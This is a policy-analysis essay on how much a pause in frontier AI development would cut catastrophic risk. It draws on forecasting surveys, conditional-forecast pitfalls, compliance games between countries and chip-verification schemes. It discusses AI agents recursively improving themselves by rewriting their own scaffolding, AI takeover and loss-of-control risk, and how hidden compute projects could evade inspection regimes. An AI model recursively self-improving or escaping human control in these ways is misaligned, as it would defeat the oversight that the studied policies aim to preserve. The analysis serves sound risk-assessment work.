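Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held the two-day AI Pathways workshop with the Future of Life Institute in spring 2023, a few weeks after the open letter. About 20 people took part, some of them professional forecasters from Metaculus and the rest experts on AI or AI policy. They began with four scenarios for 2030, listed developments that might lead to each, and forecast the most important of those developments. On average, only five or six people answered each question. The published figures are medians, and Metaculus warns against treating them as authoritative.

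The clearest comparisons concern programs like Auto-GPT, which turn a language model into an agent by calling it repeatedly. Participants estimated the chance that such agents would recursively improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model. One possible policy would restrict the interfaces (APIs) through which programs reach a model, so that a model could not call itself. Another, an export control, would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to openly release a model above some level of power.

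| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Chance of self-improvement without it | Chance of self-improvement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls together | 5% | 90% | 60% |

Companies could keep training more capable models under both policies, so neither is a pause. Self-improvement is also not in itself a catastrophe. The workshop's median forecast was a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of the world's population by 2030. If every such disaster began with this kind of self-improvement, and self-improvement stayed equally dangerous, the API restrictions would lower the risk from 2 percent to about 1.5 percent, and the two policies together would lower it to about 1.3 percent. Metaculus did not make this calculation, which favors the policies by assuming that every such disaster begins with self-improvement.

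Limits on computing power are closer to a pause. Participants gave a 15 percent chance of such limits by 2027 and expected them to slow progress. They also expected the limits to raise the chance of having more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 from 51 to 68 percent, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more compute. The group that studied this question thought the slower progress would probably outweigh the increased competition. The published results do not include estimates of the probability of catastrophe with and without the limits.

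Only one of the four scenarios, "The Pause Perdures", includes an actual pause. In it, no AI in 2030 is much more capable than GPT-4. The participants suggest this could happen if terrorists used a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal led to an international treaty against very large training runs. Metaculus doesn't estimate the scenario's probability or the risk that would remain in it.

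### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains a larger and more recent comparison. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). It defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of that period. Respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe if AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers (the slow scenario) and if it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks (the rapid scenario). The table gives the median expert's answers.

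| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. That is one of the main arguments for a pause, but the 8 points are not necessarily the reduction in risk that a pause could achieve.

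But AI progress might be slow in 2030 because researchers have run into a technical obstacle, which might still hold them back in 2060. After a pause that ended in 2032, developers would know how to continue and might have far more chips, so the risk by 2100 could be much closer to 10 percent than to 2 percent. The definition of catastrophe also differs from the usual one, because it includes disasters from which humanity recovers and leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

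The comparison also doesn't specify how long the delay is. If AI in the slow world reached the rapid world's 2030 level in 2040, the 8 points would work out to 0.8 points per year of delay. If it took until 2080, they would work out to 0.16. Both figures are within the range Carlsmith considers enough to justify waiting, but the years 2040 and 2080 are illustrative and don't come from the panel.

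In the same survey, the median expert saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. That forecast does not cover what blocking a release would achieve, and a company could continue training a model it was not allowed to release.

In a separate study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, most of them from biology or medicine, for the chance of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, which rose to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities. If the models caused the whole increase, a pause that kept them below that level would prevent 1.2 percentage points of risk for each year it lasted. The study also found that experts underestimated what existing models could do, and a pause would not remove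 capabilities that models already had.

### Tournaments and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the AI experts put it at 3 percent. These forecasts are not conditional on a pause, but they set a rough upper limit on how much a pause could reduce that risk.

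The Forecasting Research Institute later studied why such forecasts differ so much in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its 22 participants, some skeptical and some concerned about AI, each spent 25 to 100 hours on the question. Across pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the median gap between their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 22.7 percentage points. The participants also considered events that might bring their forecasts closer together by 2030. One of the most informative was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

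Some supporters of a pause hope that it would give people time to agree on how dangerous AI is. The study is mild evidence against this, since several years of ordinary news would apparently resolve little of the disagreement. But a pause devoted to safety research might produce more informative evidence than the events the participants considered.

Prediction markets mostly cover whether a pause will happen. In February 2025, traders on the market site Manifold put the chance of a pause announcement before 2026 at 4 percent in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a question copied from Metaculus. The pause had to be for safety reasons but could be any length.

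Another Manifold market, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, comes nearer to the effect of a pause but turns the question around. In September 2025, its 28 traders gave 17 percent to an effective international moratorium, 33 percent to an "AI winter" (a long stall in progress), 27 percent to a benign superintelligence and 23 percent to other reasons. The 17 percent is roughly the chance of a moratorium given survival. Someone deciding whether to support a moratorium needs the chance of survival given a moratorium:

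P(survival | moratorium) = P(moratorium | survival) × P(survival) / P(moratorium)

Suppose the overall chance of survival is 50 percent. The formula then gives an 85 percent chance of survival with a moratorium if a moratorium is 10 percent likely, but only 50 percent, the same as the overall chance, if it is 17 percent likely. The market price is therefore consistent with a moratorium helping enormously or making no difference.

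### What AI researchers expect and prefer

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

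AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Globaia reports that it covered 1,580 researchers and that the median estimate had doubled to 10 percent. The question sets no date, so readers cannot convert the answer to a yearly risk or compare it directly with forecasts for 2100.

The 10 percent is also not quite a baseline risk, because the researchers may have allowed for regulation they expected. If a researcher estimates the overall risk at 10 percent, and thinks a strict pause is 30 percent likely and would halve the risk, their estimate without a pause must be about 11.8 percent, since 0.7 × 11.8 + 0.3 × 5.9 is about 10.

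*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard University, adapted the 2023 question by adding the condition that AI advances are unimpeded. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. Most of the difference from the researchers' 5 percent probably has little to do with the added condition, because the respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered more than two years later. A second question about AI under a specified pause would have allowed a comparison of risk estimates with and without the pause.

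Surveys also measure how fast people want AI to advance. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes another survey, in which people chose when to build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible".

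Such preferences depend on both what people believe a slowdown would do and how they judge its downsides. The timing models are an example of how people can agree about the effects and still disagree about the downsides. Some researchers might also want slower progress mainly to protect jobs, and have no view on extinction. A rise in support therefore doesn't show that researchers have become more optimistic about what a pause can do.

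People can even state a preference explicitly about risk without estimating how much a pause would reduce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports its 2026 survey of national security practitioners. Of those surveyed, 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for pressing on to keep the American lead. This compares the current risk with the risk they would tolerate, but it doesn't show whether a pause would bring the current risk back below that limit.

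### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Even an ideally worded forecast, which would give the risk of catastrophe both with and without a pause, could mislead. Governments would be more likely to pause after an event that frightened them, and that event would itself be a sign of danger.

In 200 of 1,000 hypothetical futures, an alarming incident occurs because AI is hard to control. The other 800 are quiet. A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 40 percent in the alarming futures and from 10 to 5 percent in the quiet ones. Governments pause in 80 percent of the alarming futures but in only 5 percent of the quiet ones.

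| Type of future | Number of futures | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, with a pause | 160 | 40% | 64 |
| Quiet, with a pause | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Alarming, without a pause | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Quiet, without a pause | 760 | 10% | 76 |

Catastrophe follows in 66 of the 200 futures with a pause (33 percent) and in 96 of the 800 without one (12 percent). An accurate forecaster would therefore give these percentages as the risk with and without a pause. Anyone who interpreted the difference as the effect of pausing would conclude that a pause adds 21 percentage points of risk.

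The real effect of a pause is the difference in risk between two policies applied to the same 1,000 futures. If nobody ever paused, there would be 100 catastrophes in the alarming futures and 80 in the quiet ones, for a risk of 18 percent. If everybody paused, there would be 80 and 40, for a risk of 12 percent. The pause therefore lowers the risk by 6 points on average. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | pause) for the risk in futures where a pause happens, and P(catastrophe | do(pause)) for the risk if someone imposes a pause whatever the circumstances.

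The AI Pathways forecasts contain a real example of this problem. Participants put the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and at 10 percent otherwise. Metaculus set a low bar for "moderate", requiring only that the disaster prompt a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of five major powers. Given these forecasts, learning that the limits had passed would triple the estimated odds that such a disaster had occurred. If the chance of a disaster had been 25 percent beforehand, it would rise to 50 percent.

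Policies can also arrive together. The participants gave a 7 percent chance of API restrictions and a 5 percent chance of API restrictions along with export controls, so most futures with API restrictions also have export controls. Taken literally, the medians imply that API restrictions alone would leave about an 85 percent chance of self-improvement, only 5 points below the figure with no policy, whereas the headline comparison shows a fall of 23 points. Medians from five or six people need not be exactly consistent, but the 23-point fall clearly can't be credited to API restrictions alone.

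The bias can also make a pause look more effective than it is. Suppose only competent, cooperative governments would agree to a pause, and the risk is 5 percent under such governments and 25 percent under others, whether or not they pause. A pause that did nothing would then appear to reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. Forecasts conditioned on an international treaty are especially prone to this error, because a world able to sign and enforce the treaty probably has other advantages.

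Some forecasters build conditional trees, in which they estimate a distant risk twice, once assuming a nearer event happens and once assuming it doesn't. The size of the change measures how informative the event is. In the example above, a pause would be very informative because it would raise a forecaster's estimate from 16.2 percent overall to 33 percent, but the increase would come from what the pause reveals about the world.

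### Asking a better question

The writer of a forecasting question can reduce the bias by holding circumstances fixed up to the moment of decision. For example, forecasters could imagine that in March 2028 the leading AI countries have agreed to follow the result of one vote on a 12-month halt to training more capable models. They would then estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control by 2060 if the halt passes by a single vote, and if it fails by a single vote. The incidents, the politics and the state of AI are nearly the same in both cases, so the halt should account for most of the difference between the two estimates. The answer would apply only to futures in which the vote is that close.

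Another method is to ask separately about futures with and without an alarming incident, and to give each kind the same weight under both policies. In the invented example, this gives the correct answer, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points. The method works only if the question covers every important circumstance that affects both the chance of a pause and the danger. Forecasts that account for incidents but overlook government competence could still be very inaccurate.

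The question also has to state the terms of the pause and set a final date well after the pause ends. If the terms don't include a minimum length, a pause of any length can count, as in the Metaculus question about company announcements.

### Scoring forecasts of extinction

Forecasters usually learn from being wrong, and a common way to measure their errors is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true probability is q expects an average penalty of

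q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

which is smallest when p equals q, so honesty pays. With human extinction, nobody is left to collect the first penalty. The only part that can ever count is (1 − q) × p², and it is smallest when p is zero. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore answer zero, however worried they are. Markets have the same defect, because a contract that pays out after extinction is worthless to its owner. The Manifold market on survival to 2035 avoids paying anyone in that case by resolving as "not applicable".

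Survival would be only weak evidence about which risk forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the risk at 4 percent and another at 40 percent, and the deadline passes safely. The first had given survival a 96 percent chance and the second 60 percent, so the result favors the first by a factor of only 1.6. A pair of conditional forecasts, one with a pause and one without, is even harder to check because only one of them can be tested.

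The Forecasting Research Institute's projects include methods for encouraging truthful long-run forecasts (*About FRI*). One known approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. People can be rewarded within weeks, but if both groups make the same mistake, they are rewarded for it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, but notes that it rests on little empirical evidence. Lohn recommends tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

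Forecasters can also predict smaller harms, which people would survive to measure. The experts in the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. A forecast of such events with and without a pause would be at least partly checkable. Using it to estimate how much a pause would reduce extinction risk would still require a judgment about how the smaller harms relate to extinction.

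## Compliance, leakage and rival progress

Most of the estimates so far describe a pause that everyone obeys. A real pause might collapse, or it might hold in one country while another races ahead. Suppose that a pause holds with probability q and then lowers the risk of catastrophe by b percentage points, and that otherwise it raises the risk by h points. The expected reduction is

q × b − (1 − q) × h

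which is positive only if q is greater than h / (b + h). If b is 20 and h is 10, the pause needs more than a one-in-three chance of holding. With a 50 percent chance it lowers the risk by 5 points on average, and with a 90 percent chance by 17. With a 20 percent chance it adds 4 points.

People argue more about q than about h, but h can determine whether a pause lowers or raises risk. Kokotajlo thinks a broken agreement would leave the world no worse off, which amounts to setting h at zero. A pause with a 10 percent chance of success would then reduce expected risk by 2 points. If h were 10 and his other assumptions stayed the same, that pause would increase expected risk by 7 points.

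Leakage can lower b even if nobody breaks a rule, because some AI progress continues among people or in activities the pause doesn't cover. If progress continues at a quarter of its normal speed, a two-year pause delays dangerous systems by 18 months.

The models of Bostrom, Binder, McAleese and Houlden assume perfect compliance, as does Gan's model of a single laboratory. So does Greenblatt's estimate that a two-year pause would reduce risk by 10 to 15 percentage points. If such a pause had a 60 percent chance of holding and added 5 points of risk when it failed, the expected reduction would be 4 to 7 points.

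Lifland's figures for the plans in *AI 2040* already account for some failures, so multiplying them by a probability of compliance would count those failures twice.

### How soon a rival would catch up

If only the United States paused, its lead over China would limit how long it could wait without falling behind. Published estimates of that time measure either the lag, which is how long ago the leader had the abilities the follower has now, or the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped.

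Recorded Future, a security company, estimated in May 2025 that Chinese generative models were about three to six months behind American ones. The AI Futures Project put the lag at four to eight months in August 2026, but expects catching up to take longer, about a year, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would have less to learn from if American progress stopped.

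Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give a shorter estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years.

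*Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's two-country model from November 2026, shows how a six-month lag can become a 12-month catch-up. The follower advances at the speed

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leader. It closes a share δ of the gap each month, 10.6 percent in the main scenario, so it is large when the gap is wide and fades as the follower draws near. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, and own research runs at a constant speed, then

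catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If catch-up takes twice as long as the lag, u is about 3.9, and diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress before the halt. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81 percent. Nobody has measured this share. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's two judgments, and it is sensitive to them. With the same 12-month catch-up, a four-month lag implies 94 percent and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent.

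The share also implies that the follower's own research produces only as much progress as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would, which seems low for the world's second AI power. If diffusion supplied 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, catching up would take 7.6 months. With no diffusion it would take 6 months, the same as the estimate by Scher and colleagues, and if the follower also had as much compute as the leader, it would take 4.4 months.

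In Gan's single-laboratory model, pausing for 12 months instead of six can cut the remaining risk by more than half.

All these figures assume that China would try to catch up. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and mainly want AI to boost other industries. That makes a determined race less likely, though companies may have different aims. In Gan's model, a less determined follower takes only modestly longer to catch up. If its own research slows by a quarter, catching up takes 13.5 months instead of 12, because most of its progress comes from the leader.

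### One country pausing, or both

*Agreements Have a Clock* starts from the same estimate as Gan's other papers, a 75 percent risk for a single frontier at full speed. It adds a second source of danger, a follower six months behind that Gan assumes learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both race, the global risk is 80 percent. In the pauses below, the leader continues safety research, and so does the follower if it complies. The last column gives the results when the leader's full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18.

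| Policy | Global risk, 18-month takeoff | Global risk, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Only the leader pauses, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In this model, nearly all of the benefit of cooperation comes from being able to pause for longer, because a leader that pauses alone has no lead left after 12 months. The 29 and 6.7 percent figures are for pauses of different lengths. If both countries pause for only 12 months in the 18-month scenario, the risk is 27 percent, 2 points lower than if the leader pauses alone. The difference is small because the pause comes at the start of the takeoff period, and a follower that keeps racing for those 12 months only reaches a level at which models are still fairly harmless.

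The slower takeoff leaves more risk in every row. Most of the risk that remains after the 36-month joint pause comes from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the follower's safety research were as fast as the leader's, the risk would fall from 10.3 to 1.5 percent.

A bigger uncertainty is what happens when the first country completes its takeoff. The table assumes that this ends the danger from both countries, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower's takeoff also runs to completion, the risks in the 18-month scenario are much higher:

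| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 79% |

The joint pause then removes 20 percentage points of risk instead of 73, and the leader's pause removes 5 instead of 51. Leakage of the leader's safety progress would help. If the follower adopted half of it while keeping its own safety program, the leader's 12-month pause would leave a risk of 47 percent, compared with 94 percent in a race.

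Some domestic rules raise the global risk in this model. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk if nobody else is developing AI, but if a rival is racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, so the rival catches up when the systems are most dangerous. By contrast, limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute and devoting 25 percent to safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the risk to 41 percent.

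The AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk ceiling, would let the United States speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. Gan's simulated ceiling doesn't allow that. The Project also argues that a slowdown could lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. Gan's figures support the importance of security, since halving the rate of diffusion would let the leader pause alone for about 15 months and lower the remaining risk from 29 to 18 percent.

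Slowing down further can also increase the risk. If the leader keeps its usual safety research and devotes a constant share of compute to capability research, the best share is 2.5 percent, which leaves a global risk of 57 percent. At 0.85 percent, the smallest share that preserves the lead, the risk is 72 percent, with 59 percentage points coming from the follower.

### Why an agreement might last only 19 months

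The simulation behind these tables assumes that joint pauses hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* separately uses a game with invented payoffs to examine whether two governments would want to comply. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race.

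Monitoring can change this. If inspections would expose a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of exposing it within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). The other country then resumes development, and the cheater gets only the racing payoff. Cheating stops being attractive when

exp(−mw) × 3.2 + [1 − exp(−mw)] × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. That limits m to about 0.056. The response time, w, therefore has to be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

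If the follower advances secretly, the response time is the time it needs to catch up. This is 12 months when the pause begins, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later can go faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although neither country's capability has changed. It drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed the benefit of cooperation.

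If an agreement ended in an orderly way at that point, the risk would be between 27 percent, the figure for a 12-month joint pause, and 6.7 percent, the figure for a 24-month one. The next table shows how the date changes under other assumptions, all for a planned 36-month pause.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
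| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never pays |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| Two equal countries; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Two equal countries; a 6-month lead is decisive | never pays |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In the simulation, it cuts the risk that remains under a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk that the game assumes under cooperation, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. As a result, cheating is less tempting, both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, and the response time they need falls to 5.44 months.

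Halving the cost of monitoring lets the countries afford twice as much of it, so 3.45 months is enough. The countries then do better by cooperating until month 31.8, when too little of the planned pause remains for a secret project to catch up before development resumes.

These dates depend heavily on the invented payoffs. The game assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, half of what the simulation gives. If governments believed the simulation, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating with a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to resume would then not be credible, and an agreement could work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, cooperation would bring so little benefit that it would stop being worthwhile almost immediately.

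Gan's dates also don't determine the probability q. The game shows when honest behavior is in a country's interest, but both countries might still race because each expects the other to. And the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would expose a secret advance in time in only 32 percent of cases, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

### Chips and algorithms

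*AI 2040* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement both rely on inspecting the computing power that AI development needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds under deliberately pessimistic assumptions that countries could probably verify rules for AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

*AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, and each would move nearly all its existing chips to data centers that the other could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The AI Futures Project warns that without this preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while to reassure the other.

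As a worst case, the plan then assumes that a government has hidden the remaining 1.5 percent and uses them to build a dangerous military AI. By the plan's calculations, this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish the slowdown within a decade or two.

Gan's formulas allow a rough check. Suppose the project starts when AI can fully automate coding, has 1.5 percent of the leader's compute at that point, uses all of it for capability research and never gets more. The project would then take about 15 years to make the progress the leader makes in 18 months at full speed.

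The check leaves out ideas from outside the project. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. If this made the hidden project's chips three times as productive each year, the 15 years would shrink to about four, or to about seven at a rate of 1.5 times a year. These figures are crude, and progress in algorithms might slow under an agreement, but they show why it matters so much that the two proposals treat research differently.

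*AI 2040* proposes publishing all AI research. This would make violations easier to notice and give companies less reason to pursue discoveries they can't keep to themselves, but hidden projects would also have access to the results. Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit research that advances general AI or undermines verification. They think governments could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

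Their limits on computing power explain why they consider the ban necessary. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

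If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after about 4.2 years a run of 10²² operations could match what took 10²⁴ at the start. People could then get the results the original limit allowed from runs that need no approval. At 1.5 times a year, this would take more than 11 years. A single discovery could also shorten the time considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

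| | *AI 2040*, Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | continues below a rising limit, then pauses at the level of top human experts | prohibited above 10²⁴ operations |
| Chips | 98.5% located; the rest assumed hidden | more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Research on algorithms | public | prohibited where it advances general AI |
| Intended length | about a decade | until AI is safe to develop, possibly decades |
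| Estimated risk under the plan | 28% for a takeover | none |

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement could have prevented superintelligence if governments had adopted it when the paper was written, but they acknowledge that the political will was missing and that new methods could weaken the agreement. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. They give no figure for b or q, so their proposal can't be placed on the same scale as the other estimates.

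They argue that a late pause is harder to enforce. Once an AI can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project would rather pause late, because safety research is more productive then. In the formula, waiting may raise b and lower q. For example, an early pause might have a 70 percent chance of holding and remove 20 points of risk if it does, while a late one might have a 40 percent chance and remove 30. If failure adds 10 points in both cases, the early pause lowers the risk by 11 points on average and the late one by 6.

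## Short pauses, indefinite moratoria and how development restarts

Even if every country obeys a pause, much of the danger returns when development restarts. By then, developers may have far more computing power than when they stopped. This surplus, called the compute overhang, can let them make up much of the lost time. If installed compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a one-year pause leaves developers with four times as much and a two-year pause with sixteen times as much.

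### What developers do with the spare compute

Because development speed in Gan's model grows only with the square root of compute, developers would restart at twice the old speed after a one-year pause and at four times the old speed after a two-year pause. The advantage shrinks as development proceeds, because compute would also have grown without a pause. Suppose a pause of d months comes at the start of an 18-month takeoff, and half of all compute then goes back to capability research. The takeoff ends in month T, where

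2^(T/12) = 2^(d/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1

The last two columns of the table compare the speed of development with what it would have been at the same level of capability without a pause.

| Pause | Compute at restart | Takeoff after restart | Net delay | Speed at restart | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 months | – | – | – |
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |
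| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2 times | 1.35 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 8 times | 3.5 times |

A six-month pause, the minimum that the 2023 letter asked for, would gain less than two and a half months. Longer pauses gain a larger share of their length, but development is faster when it restarts. After a three-year pause, AI would go from automating coding to outperforming the top experts in under four months, which leaves little time to find a fault in one system before the next one arrives.

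In Gan's formula, the danger of each step in capability does not depend on how fast it happens. If the danger instead rises in proportion to speed, faster development after a 12-month pause would alone make the last steps of the takeoff 35 percent more dangerous, while the extra safety research would make them less dangerous. The next table combines the two effects for a 12-month pause. It is an illustration based on Gan's learning rates and leaves out the danger from models that are merely running.

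| Productivity of safety research | Usual share of compute for safety | Freed compute goes to safety during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's fitted rate | last steps 14% less dangerous | 74% less dangerous |
| Half that rate | 8% more dangerous | 41% less dangerous |

So a pause of the same length can leave the most dangerous steps safer or riskier, depending on what the chips are used for. The laboratory could also hold development to its old pace after the pause and give the surplus to safety research, as in Gan's learn-then-replay policy. This would require a rule that stays in force after the pause.

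### Would the hardware keep growing?

Nobody has observed how chip production changes during an AI pause, so the six-month doubling time is an assumption. One reason to expect some growth is that a halt to training leaves existing models in service, and their customers would still pay for computing power.

Investors might nonetheless lose interest. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from November, wolajacy (2026) attributes AI progress to rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, wolajacy argues, and a pause would probably end that momentum and bring on an AI winter, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

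If that is right, the overhang would be much smaller. In his essay for the 2023 Debate Week, Matthew Barnett estimated that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If installed compute grew only at that rate during a one-year pause, it would rise by about a third instead of quadrupling. Even if the six-month doubling then resumed, the pause would gain about 10.5 months instead of 5.2.

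Better algorithms could add to the surplus. Barnett cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, a year of algorithmic progress makes each chip 2.5 times as effective. If hardware also quadruples, developers have ten times as much effective compute, and even with the slow hardware growth of an AI winter they have 3.3 times as much. A pause that stops large training runs but allows research on algorithms would therefore leave an overhang even if chip sales collapsed.

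An agreement could limit the hardware part by requiring its members to be able to destroy any chips built after it begins. If compute doubled every six months for two years, the new chips would make up fifteen sixteenths of the total, and destroying them would return everyone to the starting level. But the members would have to destroy the chips just when they had stopped trusting each other, unless each side could disable the other's.

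### How a short or badly run pause could backfire

Nora Belrose's 2023 essay included the overhang in a broader case against pausing. She argued that alignment researchers learn by experimenting on the most capable models, so a pause would slow their work too. Hardware and algorithms would meanwhile improve, and capabilities would jump once governments lifted the pause. The result would be a fast takeoff, with little learned during the pause. Belrose did not estimate how much risk this would add.

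Her first argument was stronger in 2023, when, in Amodei's view, models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If he is right that current models are rich enough to study, researchers would have plenty to do during a pause that kept those models available. Her second argument depends on the growth of compute and the rules for restarting development, so having better models to study doesn't address it.

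Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Some concern the terms of the pause. Poorly designed regulation might produce "safety theater", in which companies meet formal requirements without reducing risk. An exemption for national security might push AI into the military, with less oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. Other harms could occur without a pause. If calls for one are ignored and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warning lose credibility.

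In his version of the overhang argument, a pause also means society misses the chance to adapt gradually to slightly stronger systems. He adds that if the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, governments may lose the ability to control them at all, because there would be no data center to inspect.

One reader of the paper objected that most of the list describes failed pauses. The reader argued that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was a consensus that development was safe. Existing AI systems would remain in use, so people could keep adapting to them. This is a fair description of the pause to aim for, but an estimate of what a pause would achieve has to include the failures, weighted by how likely they are. Bostrom gives no probability for any of his 14 harms.

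### Ending on a date or on a condition

A fixed-term pause ends whether or not anyone has made AI safer. PauseAI instead proposes a halt that would last until people know how to build more powerful systems safely.

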